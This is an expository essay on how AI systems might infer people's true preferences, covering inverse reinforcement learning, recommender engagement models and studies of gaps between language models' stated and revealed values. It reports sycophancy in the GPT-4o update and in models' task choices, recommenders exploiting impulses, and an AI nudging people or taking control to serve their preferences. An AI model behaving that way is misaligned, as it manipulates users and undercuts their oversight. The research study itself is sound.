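In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when we ask.

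This reply is convincing about Joe, whose judgement changes with his surroundings. It is less convincing about a drinker who agrees, while drinking, that he ought to be at home. His judgement is the same in the bar and at the mirror, and only his behaviour differs. An AI could tell these cases apart by asking the person in both places what he ought to do. If his answers agreed, it could act on them without assuming a hidden rational agent.

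A later defence of purification no longer depends on finding a rational process inside the person. It defines purified preferences as those the person would have if their attitudes fitted together but were otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. The drinker intends to keep his family, believes that he can do so only if he stops drinking, and believes that stopping is up to him, yet he doesn't intend to stop. We can identify the conflict between these attitudes without knowing how he came to have them.

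But he could remove the clash either by deciding to stop drinking or by no longer intending to keep his family, as the drinker in Caplan's original story does. Defenders can reply that giving up his family would clash with many of his other attitudes, such as his plans for his daughter's birthday. If the two changes were still equally small, defenders would choose between them using general knowledge of what is good for people. That is a sensible way to help a drinker, but an AI that used it would no longer be relying only on his preferences.

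### What he would want if he knew more

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this would give him box B.

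This proposal favours the reflective part of a person. An unconscious wish would count if the person would accept it after learning about it, as the woman might accept that she misses her brother. The drinker's craving would probably lose its influence, because he wishes he didn't have it. The number theorist's case is less clear. If he learned that his interest in philanthropy began when it offered him more status, he might return to mathematics, but he might reconsider again if he learned that his love of mathematics began the same way.

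In the comments on Dai's post, one reader argued that the method works only as far as someone's desires can be separated from their beliefs. His example was the man behind the Time Cube website, who believed that four days happen at once in each rotation of the earth. The man's identity and values were so tangled up with these beliefs that there might be no single correct way to extrapolate what he would want. Another commenter warned against predicting the results of a process that nobody could yet specify. The first reader suggested that extrapolation might turn out like medicine, with many techniques that work fairly well and no unified theory.

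### Values as feelings

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from feelings rather than reflection. He argues that choices are a poor guide to values, and cites an experiment in which children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would get the treats from the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five anyway, though they surely didn't prefer fewer treats.

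Sotala's definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns from rewards. A reward is what the system gets now, while the value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from then on. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts we have come to associate with reward, and that the brain records these associations partly as good or bad feelings about the concepts. Someone whose friends have brought him much happiness may come to value friendship for its own sake.

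An AI using this definition would learn what a person finds rewarding, map their feelings about different concepts, and use the map to rank possible futures. If it was unsure about a future, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it. It would also check its own plans against the map, so it wouldn't rewrite the person's brain to make them happier if that went against their values.

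Any concept can be a value in this sense, whether the person is conscious of it or not, so Sotala doesn't favour either of Dai's two parts. But liking and wanting depend on different processes in the brain, and he does favour liking. The drinker's craving for whiskey therefore counts for little if he no longer enjoys it, and for more if he still does. Sotala calls this choice a preliminary conjecture, and concedes that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as the drinker does.

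When a person's values conflict, Sotala's AI would predict how they would resolve the conflict by considering each side until one felt right. The result might depend on which side the person considered first. Sotala suggests that the AI could use this freedom to nudge people, if they allowed it, towards whichever values were easiest to satisfy. For a drinker, those might be the values he most regrets, because it is much easier to supply him with whiskey than to repair his marriage.

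### Adding up small preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, proposed in 2019 that an AI should combine a person's many partial preferences into an overall set. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, as when someone thinks "I wish I were rich" or decides against a dark alley for fear of a mugging. Armstrong looks for these in people's mental models of the world, because behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what someone prefers. The AI would ask brief hypothetical questions, or work out how the person would answer them, because a long conversation might create new preferences.

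It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, give each a weight and add them together. Second-order preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others. Suppose the drinker's craving has a weight of 6 and his wish to be a sober father has a weight of 5. If his wish not to want whiskey halves the craving's weight to 3, the wish to be a sober father outweighs it. But a vague wish to be different wouldn't necessarily override something he strongly desired.

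Armstrong's method therefore counts unconscious preferences but lets the reflective part of the mind change how much weight they get. He admits that some cases are awkward, since people who fear flying often want to lose the fear, but few want to feel nothing on a rollercoaster. He also hopes that adding preferences will reveal compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies might work for a charity and play violent video games.

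The weights bring back the problem of scale, because tripling the craving's weight would make whiskey the preferred choice. Extending small preferences to new situations may be harder still. An AI that knows someone wants happy minds to exist still has to work out which physical systems have minds. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tried the procedure on a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, which suggested to him that there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

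### Asking people to reflect

An AI could help people reflect and then ask what they think, instead of predicting what they would think on reflection. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested this with 21 people who watched a simulated farmer gathering apples near other farmers' orchards. Each person judged whether the farmer was behaving respectfully in a few examples and explained why. GPT-3.5, a language model, then suggested what seemed to matter to them and what else they might consider, and they replied. The model used this conversation to predict the person's judgements of new scenes.

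The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, where guessing would give 50, compared with 59 per cent when people explained their judgements without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save, and accuracy was 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without it. Simple neural networks reached 79 per cent in the second study, but they learned from 30 examples per person, while the dialogue used six. Newer language models might do much better than GPT-3.5.

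This method gives more weight to what people can put into words. One participant relied on "vibes" in difficult cases, which a language model can learn little from. The judge who unknowingly favours men would sincerely say that he cares about qualifications, and the system would learn a rule that he doesn't follow.

Several people also revised their ideas during the conversations. They began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and changed it after seeing new examples or reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as people working out what they value. But participants judged the test scenes after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their judgements better partly because it had influenced them. If people don't notice such influence, the AI acts like Dai's unconscious part, which edits values that the conscious part then takes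 for its own. Researchers could test for this influence by randomly giving similar people different suggestions. If people's final ideas of respect reliably followed the suggestions they received, the system would be supplying their preferences as well as learning them.

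## What behaviour can reveal about a person's preferences

A system that watches people instead of questioning them has fewer chances to suggest ideas to them, and it has far more evidence. The standard method for learning what people want from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a score, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

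Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function to act on. A car that has learned that drivers want to arrive quickly without hitting anything can apply this on a road it has never seen, unlike a car that only copies steering movements.

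Even if a person plans perfectly, their behaviour doesn't completely determine the reward function. Doubling every score leaves all their choices the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious ambiguity. The reward function *r* predicts the same behaviour as

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the next situation. *E* averages over the possible next situations, *β* discounts the future, and Φ can assign any number to each situation. If we ignore discounting and let Φ be −10 inside a bar and 0 everywhere else, *r*′ adds 10 when the drinker walks in and subtracts 10 when he leaves. The two cancel out, so we can't tell from his visits which function is his. This is mostly harmless, because an AI serving either function would make the same plans for him as long as his surroundings stayed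 the same.

### Four explanations of one drinker

People don't plan perfectly, and this creates a worse ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what a person wants. The planner *p* is the procedure that turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases. Together they produce the policy *π*, which is what the person does in every possible situation:

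p(R) = π

An observer sees only *π*. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. The first three rows of the table show the simplest planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann found, applied to the drinker.

| Planner | Reward function | Why he drinks |
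|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest score | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Drinking scores highest |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest score | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | Drinking scores lowest |
| Indifferent: ignores the scores | 0 for everything | He would drink whatever he wanted |
| Flawed: gives too much weight to pleasures close at hand | His family scores higher than whiskey | The whiskey is close at hand |

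The first row resembles the Cynic's Theory and the last resembles the Naive Theory. They predict exactly the same behaviour, but they would lead an AI to help him in opposite ways.

Listening to the drinker doesn't solve the problem, because *π* includes everything he says. If he weeps and tells his wife he hates drinking, the reward function in the first row gives him a point for weeping and another for saying so. More experiments don't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the drinker would do in every situation, including whether he would press Alexander's red and green buttons. Those buttons seem informative only because we assume that someone who wants cookies would press a button that delivers them.

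A wrong guess could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about regret, which is the reward lost by not following the best plan. Whatever an AI does, some reward function that fits the behaviour will make its regret at least half the greatest possible regret. Suppose the drinker cares only about whiskey or only about sobriety, and the AI can't tell which. If it picks one, it may lose him everything, whereas tossing a coin will lose him half on average, and without more information it can't do better.

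### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
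2. A few extra lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into any of the first three pairs in the table. So those pairs are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A realistic pair must also contain information about which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. So it is probably more complex.

Suppose, for illustration, that the drinker's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, the first pair takes 1,000,100, and a realistic account of his impatience takes 1,000,600. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it would favour the first pair over the realistic account by 2⁵⁰⁰ to one.

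The third step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so a description of someone's behaviour doesn't contain that information. Someone could still design a programming language in which the realistic pair had the shortest code, but they would have to know that pair first.

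Simplicity also fails in a way that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Take the flawed planner who loves his family, reverse all his rewards, and then reverse the planner so that it pursues low scores instead of high ones. The two changes cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R)

The new pair takes hardly any extra code, so a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish a man who loves his family from one who hates them and chooses actions that work against his own goals.

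### What has to be assumed

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we didn't learn these "normative assumptions" from observation. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, such as the assumption that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions resolve conflicts within a person, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes, or describe how people would like to be improved, for instance by losing their "unconscious prejudices and fears". Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand.

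Some assumptions about the drinker are easy to accept. We can exclude the anti-rational planner by assuming that people don't reliably pursue the opposite of what they want, and the indifferent planner by assuming that they want something. This still leaves the possibility that he is rational and loves whiskey. To exclude that, we must assume that some of what he does is a mistake, and Caplan argued that it isn't. Telling an AI to discount unconscious fears would build in Alexander's position before the AI had observed anybody.

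*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people have a reward function. Being unsure which reward function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Joe in the cafeteria may have no ranking of cake and fruit. This is harder to notice because, by the theorem, some reward function will always fit his choices.

Looking inside a person's head might help us work out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. Her goals in the two cases are opposites. If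 we could read the program in her head, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and makes her bet when that chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and makes her bet when it is low.

To read it, we would have to know which part of the program represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. In the drinker's case, we might find that seeing a bar brings up a stored value that contains no information about what whiskey is worth to him now. That would support the flawed planner explanation, but we would still be assuming that a value stored this way isn't one of the things he wants.

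### Assuming a particular mistake

Researchers can also assume that people make a particular kind of error, then estimate the error and the preferences together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for false beliefs and for the steep discounting of later rewards that Ainslie described. Their simulated people walk around a small grid looking for lunch. One prefers a vegetarian café but takes the shortest route there, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation. Another has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The detour is evidence of both the preference and the temptation, because someone who preferred doughnuts, or was never tempted by them, would have no reason to make it.

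In one test, somebody ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also thought so. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges were close to evenly split. But a program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that the person preferred doughnuts, as we would by counting meals.

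When people were not told how much the walker knew, some suggested that he had wanted noodles but found the noodle shop closed, or that he didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop. In this case, both the human judges and the program rated explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences above temptation. If the drinker takes a long way home, we should likewise check whether the usual road was closed before concluding that he was avoiding the bar.

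Evans and colleagues judged their program by how well it agreed with people, and acknowledged that the field needs a better standard. The theorem also applies to their method. The first pair in the table fits the detour perfectly by giving the walker a point for taking it. The program reaches a more sensible answer because its designers assumed that people are impatient in a particular way.

### Someone who is still finding out

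A person may also act badly because they haven't yet discovered what they like, as when someone new to films tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer could learn from watching such a person. They first considered a "no-regret" learner. Over *T* choices, this person's regret is

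T × R(best option) − (sum of the rewards actually received)

and it must grow more slowly than *T*, so that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that the person's latest choice is their favourite will do almost as well as the learner, with a total loss at most one unit larger when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The observer can't find out how much the learner likes anything else, though. Suppose a woman watches a thriller every night. She has no regret whether she likes only thrillers or likes every genre equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any method of inferring her preferences from it must be wrong in at least one of them, and its total error grows with every prediction.

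The second kind of learner makes random mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. The mistakes then reveal how strong the preferences are. Once the learner knows what she likes,

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(share of *a* ÷ share of *b*)

where *β* measures how consistently she chooses what she values more. If she watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time and comedies 30 per cent, and *β* is 1, thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that estimates like this improve as she learns and the observer sees more choices. They left open whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of success, including how well the observer could choose on her behalf.

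Neither model fits the drinker. If drinking is bad for him by his own standards, his average loss never shrinks, so he isn't a no-regret learner. If we treat his mistakes as random, and he drinks on five nights out of seven, we will conclude that he values drinking more than staying sober by ln 2.5, or about 0.92, and we will infer a stronger preference the more often he gives in.

### Crisps and videos

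Social media platforms infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will put it out of reach.

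In their model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. Each video appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and the user then goes straight on to the next. If a video doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether to stay. Once she has had enough, she will therefore watch an average of

p / (1 − p)

more videos before she can leave. That is one video if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. A platform that moved from the first kind of content to the second would see her sessions grow by eight videos, all of them unwanted. Even if it cared only about her happiness, it would count this as a success as long as it assumed that longer sessions mean happier users. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place. If the platform keeps raising *p*, her use may climb steadily until visits are no longer worth it to her, and then stop altogether.

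Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day. Videos can match a user's preferences, and also irrational weaknesses such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R and Δ_p measure how far the video is from matching the preferences and the weaknesses. Its value to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², compared with 0 for doing something else. Suppose one video has squared distances of 0.05 and 0.70. The user finishes it 47 per cent of the time, and it is worth 5. Another, with squared distances of 0.12 and 0.14, keeps the user to the end 77 per cent of the time but is worth −2.

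In the simulation, a system that had full information about its users and tried to make them finish videos succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, with an average value to users of −2.4. When a system chose only by their preferences, they finished about 46 per cent of the time, with an average value of about 3. The simulation's assumptions partly produce this result, because users gain nothing from having their weaknesses exploited. But there is still a risk in the method that Evans and colleagues used. A program that learns how impatient the drinker is could help him avoid the bar, or it could send him a discount just as he walks past. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even an AI with a correct model of his preferences might take control away from him, because it would expect to satisfy them better than he does.

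### Steering a recommender

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks whether users can correct a recommender themselves. In this model, reflective choice determines whether a user engages with a recommendation, and impulse determines how long she then stays. The recommender prefers whatever earns it the most time per recommendation. If she always engages with the content she wants, and engages with a share *f* of the content she doesn't, she can turn the recommender away from the unwanted kind only if

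f × (average stay for unwanted content) < (average stay for wanted content)

If the average stay is 10 minutes for unwanted content and 2.5 minutes for wanted content, the recommender will favour wanted content only when *f* is below 2.5/10, or 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, unwanted content still produces 3 minutes of viewing per recommendation, compared with 2.5 for wanted content. At 20 per cent, it produces only 2 minutes. Someone who used to accept everything and now refuses half of the unwanted videos has made a real effort, but the recommender will still favour those videos.

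Refusing also costs her something, since content she'd rather not be shown may still be mildly enjoyable. And if many other users love that content, the recommender will tend to assume that she does too. With enough of them, she will refuse it only if she looks far enough ahead:

recommendations she takes into account > r_w / (r_w − r_u)

Here *r_w* and *r_u* are how much she values wanted and unwanted content. If they are 10 and 8, she has to think more than 5 recommendations ahead, and if they are 10 and 9, more than 10. A user with less foresight accepts everything, and the recommender keeps showing her content she likes less.

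Shirali finds that a button for signalling disinterest makes this easier, even if using it is a slight nuisance. If the nuisance to her is 0.5 in the first example, the threshold falls from 5 to 4.25. Even if the nuisance were almost zero, the threshold would fall only to about 4. The formula also implies that the button helps least when unwanted content holds people's attention for much longer than wanted content, which is when they most need help.

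### What clicks leave out

Engagement data may be misleading from the start. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour mostly learns about the reactions. It then shows people more of what they react to, which can change them, and learns from their new responses. Collecting more of the same data won't fix this, because the system would only get better at predicting reactions. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the designers of engagement-based feeds aim to trigger fast, automatic thinking. Lerman's argument doesn't depend on the designers' intent, since a system could learn to trigger such thinking without anyone planning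 it.

Lerman offers a theory to explain earlier findings but does not test it with a new experiment. Distrusting every fast reaction would also be a mistake. Someone who laughs at a joke within a second has probably enjoyed it. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point with their party example, in which the host can safely refill the salad bowl.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes a more cautious way to interpret behaviour. Someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it, or may be busy or distracted, so the system records several possible explanations and waits for more evidence. It requires 20 explicit or 50 implicit pieces of supporting evidence for a long-term preference. This should filter out most accidents, but it won't filter out a regular mistake, because a man who drinks every night against his own judgement will reach the 50-piece threshold in under two months.

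Another approach is to ask people what they want. *Compass* (2026) presents a tool that prompts people to say this while they are using a video feed, because their viewing can gradually pull the recommendations away from it. But people's statements can mislead too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI's help, although it had almost no correlation with their choices. They ranked the effort a task required lower, although its correlation was about 0.6. The average ranks were close, at 2.06 and 2.18, which suggests that participants mainly overestimated urgency rather than overlooked effort.

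A system can also describe someone's behaviour correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) reports that a system for inferring people's motives identified a tension between one participant's research and his cooking with friends, and treated it as harmful. He agreed that the tension existed but didn't think it was harmful. The system's conclusion apparently relied on an assumption that research should come first, which his behaviour could not have shown.

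### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this happened. In training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt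 it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later said that this was "the wrong call". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the numbers looked good.

People press OpenAI's thumbs-up button deliberately and are normally aware of liking an answer, so their ratings need not reveal unconscious preferences. Suppose the chatbot tells a man that his business plan is brilliant. He approves because he believes it, and regrets his rating when the business fails. He wanted a successful business all along and was wrong about the plan, so his rating can be explained without an unconscious preference for flattery. Another user might recognise the flattery, enjoy it anyway and give the same rating. Asking both of them again after a year would help to tell them apart, because only the first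 would have learned something that changed his mind.

### Two systems and one person

Models with two systems can extract a surprising amount from choices. In the model of Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, a person deliberates with probability *d* and takes the best option. Otherwise they choose at random, in proportion to how attractive each option seems at first glance. The chance that they choose the best option is

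d + (1 − d) × (its attractiveness ÷ the total attractiveness of all the options)

Suppose a man thinks salad is best but deliberates only a fifth of the time. Otherwise he goes by first impressions, and three other dishes are each three times as attractive as salad at first glance. If the menu has salad and one other dish, he chooses salad with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4. With two other dishes, he chooses salad with probability 0.31 and each of the others with probability 0.34. Salad is his least frequent choice on both kinds of menu, so counting his meals would suggest that he likes it least. But adding the third dish raises the odds of salad against the second from 0.67 to 0.92, and in this model only the best option always gains in this way, so we can infer that he thinks salad is best. We can also predict that he will choose salad most often from all four dishes, with probability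 0.28 against 0.24 for each of the others.

The calculation works only if the man chooses in this way, and even then it doesn't show that he contains two agents. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula describes someone who sometimes remembers which option was best and otherwise guesses, or someone who sometimes follows a recommended ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they use the names "system 1" and "system 2" for vividness and don't rely on the psychology behind them. They also assume from the outset that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. This assumption is normative, and their model's success at explaining long sessions doesn't justify it.

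Shirali's model represents the impulsive system only as an average length of stay. The system has no information or goals of its own, so Hanson would have nothing to bargain with. A platform could look for something more like an agent by turning off autoplay for some users. If autoplay had kept them watching merely by acting as a cue, they should watch less and not miss the extra videos. If they started searching for similar videos elsewhere, they would be pursuing an outcome. Addicts also seek out what they crave, so the platform would still have to ask these users whether they were glad to have found the videos.

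## Stated and revealed preferences in AI models

A platform can ask users whether they were glad to have watched a video. Developers can ask a language model similar questions, but they also have to decide how far to trust the answers. A model trained to be helpful will usually say that it wants to help, but its choices may also reflect other tendencies that it never mentions.

Nobody knows whether language models are aware of anything, so "unconscious" needs a weaker meaning for them than for people, one that assumes nothing about experience. Here, information in a model is unconscious if it influences what the model writes but doesn't appear in the model's reports about itself. The model may be unable to report the information, or it may be able to report it but not do so. The second case is closer to Caplan's original drinker, who knows he prefers whiskey but doesn't say so.

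### Choosing a task and having to do it

Most earlier researchers asked models which of two things they preferred, and the answer had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers start work on whatever they chose.

In one experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Three jobs were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. For the same amount of writing, models usually picked the short version more often when the job was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that don't, though the second figure could be chance.

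In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers had also let models write whatever they liked, then composed 20 questions that would call for that kind of writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine types of real question. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, which chess players use for their ratings:

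chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

The most and least popular types were usually more than 600 points apart, so a model would choose the most popular about 97 per cent of the time. A question lost 310 points if an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome, so a model would pick it over a similar question without that drawback only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids having to disappoint the user rather than flattering them. But a model trained to avoid hurting people might make the same choices. One way to tell the two apart would be to have the user say that she wants the blunt truth.

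Economists hold people to their choices to give them a reason to be honest. Someone who falsely claims to love filing will regret it if she then has to file all afternoon. This works for a model only if sorting 160 words is a burden to it, and we don't know that it is. The experiment does show that the models' choices lead to action, which a questionnaire can't show.

It is unclear whether these choices express preferences or something more like urges. A preference should guide action across different situations, but a model might pick a leisure question because it is already disposed to write that sort of answer. When Wang and colleagues let the models write essays on anything, another model classed 84 per cent of the 400 essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. When the same models had free time with a web browser and a computer to program, Claude Opus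 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. So the taste for contemplation did not obviously carry over. A variant of Alexander's button test would help to explain why models avoid tedious tasks. If a model stopped avoiding long lists once a program could sort them, it had been avoiding the work and not the result.

Wang and colleagues think many of these tendencies are unintended, since customers want help with tedious work. The researchers couldn't check where the tendencies came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before assistant training.

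### How the question changes the answer

To compare what a model says it values with what it chooses, we need to test the same model on both. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) first asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflicted, and ranked the values again by which ones the models favoured. In some versions, a model could also answer that two options were equal or that it depended.

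| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings | Its correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| May decline to choose | Must choose | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| May decline to choose | May decline to choose | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Llama's values didn't change between the first two rows. Forcing the model to answer had made weak or missing preferences look firm, and leaving these out gave a ranking that matched the dilemmas much better. The last column, based on 16 models, shows that whether better models are more consistent also depends on the format. Only the middle figure is statistically significant.

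Some models declined to choose in nearly every dilemma, so the researchers had to rank those models' values from the few choices left. These rankings are noisy, like the awareness scores of people shown hidden words, so the low correlation in the third row is very weak evidence that the models contradict themselves.

A model that answers "it depends" may resemble Joe in the cafeteria, who has no settled ranking of cake and fruit. It may also have learned that committing itself gets it into trouble. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of their general questions, although it did take sides in concrete cases. They left it out of their main comparison, which covered GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each principle, they calculated

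D = |share of concrete choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. For example, a model that endorsed a principle in nine out of ten wordings might follow it in only 53 per cent of concrete cases.

Some of these gaps are not real inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve when that would hit two people. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a departure from the principle, but the original question was only about sacrificing one person. Wang and colleagues object that the concrete cases were still hypothetical, so neither set of answers shows what a model would do.

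The values a model expresses can also vary with the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small open models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. The models either made a brief choice or wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they ranked highest. The values behind the brief choices correlated only weakly with those in the long answers. Nair and Wang inferred values from the choices in the brief answers but from the order of arguments in the long ones, which could explain part of the mismatch. However, the order also changed between answers with different numbers of arguments, and some models were inconsistent even when they answered the same question again at the same length. Training the models as assistants improved their consistency only modestly. All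 five were far smaller than today's leading models, which may be more consistent.

If a model's choices departed from its values only through oversight, we might expect a reminder to help. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by adding each model's own ranking of values to its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. The reminder rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. These results give us reason to doubt that the rankings guide the models' choices.

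### Associations that models disavow

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They gave a model two names or groups and a list of words, and told it to write one of the two after each word. Suppose a model writes "Ben" after eight of ten words about careers and "Julia" after seven of ten words about the home. We add the shares that fit the stereotype and subtract 1:

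bias = 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. Bai's team tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found strong bias in most cases, although the models showed little bias when asked directly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same pattern with seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked explicitly, but mostly paired positive words with "cisgender" and negative ones with "transgender".

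The model test is less like the human test than it seems. The human test relies on reaction times, which people find hard to control, while the model writes its answer openly and could in principle alternate the names. The model also can't answer that neither name fits, so when it has to put a name after "salary", it may draw on what it knows people commonly assume, without treating the assumption as true. The test therefore shows that a stereotype can influence a model's output even when the model disavows it, but not that the model holds the stereotype as an opinion.

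An opinion should also respond to reasons. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that answered the same test directly with models that reasoned first, and reports that reasoning selectively reduced social bias. This suggests some flexibility, but a model that reasons for longer may recognise the test and give the approved answer. A more informative test would be to tell the model that Julia runs a company while Ben looks after their children. If the model changed its answers for this couple and no other, it would be using the information rather than following an association that leads it to give Ben the career words.

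### Explanations that leave out the cause

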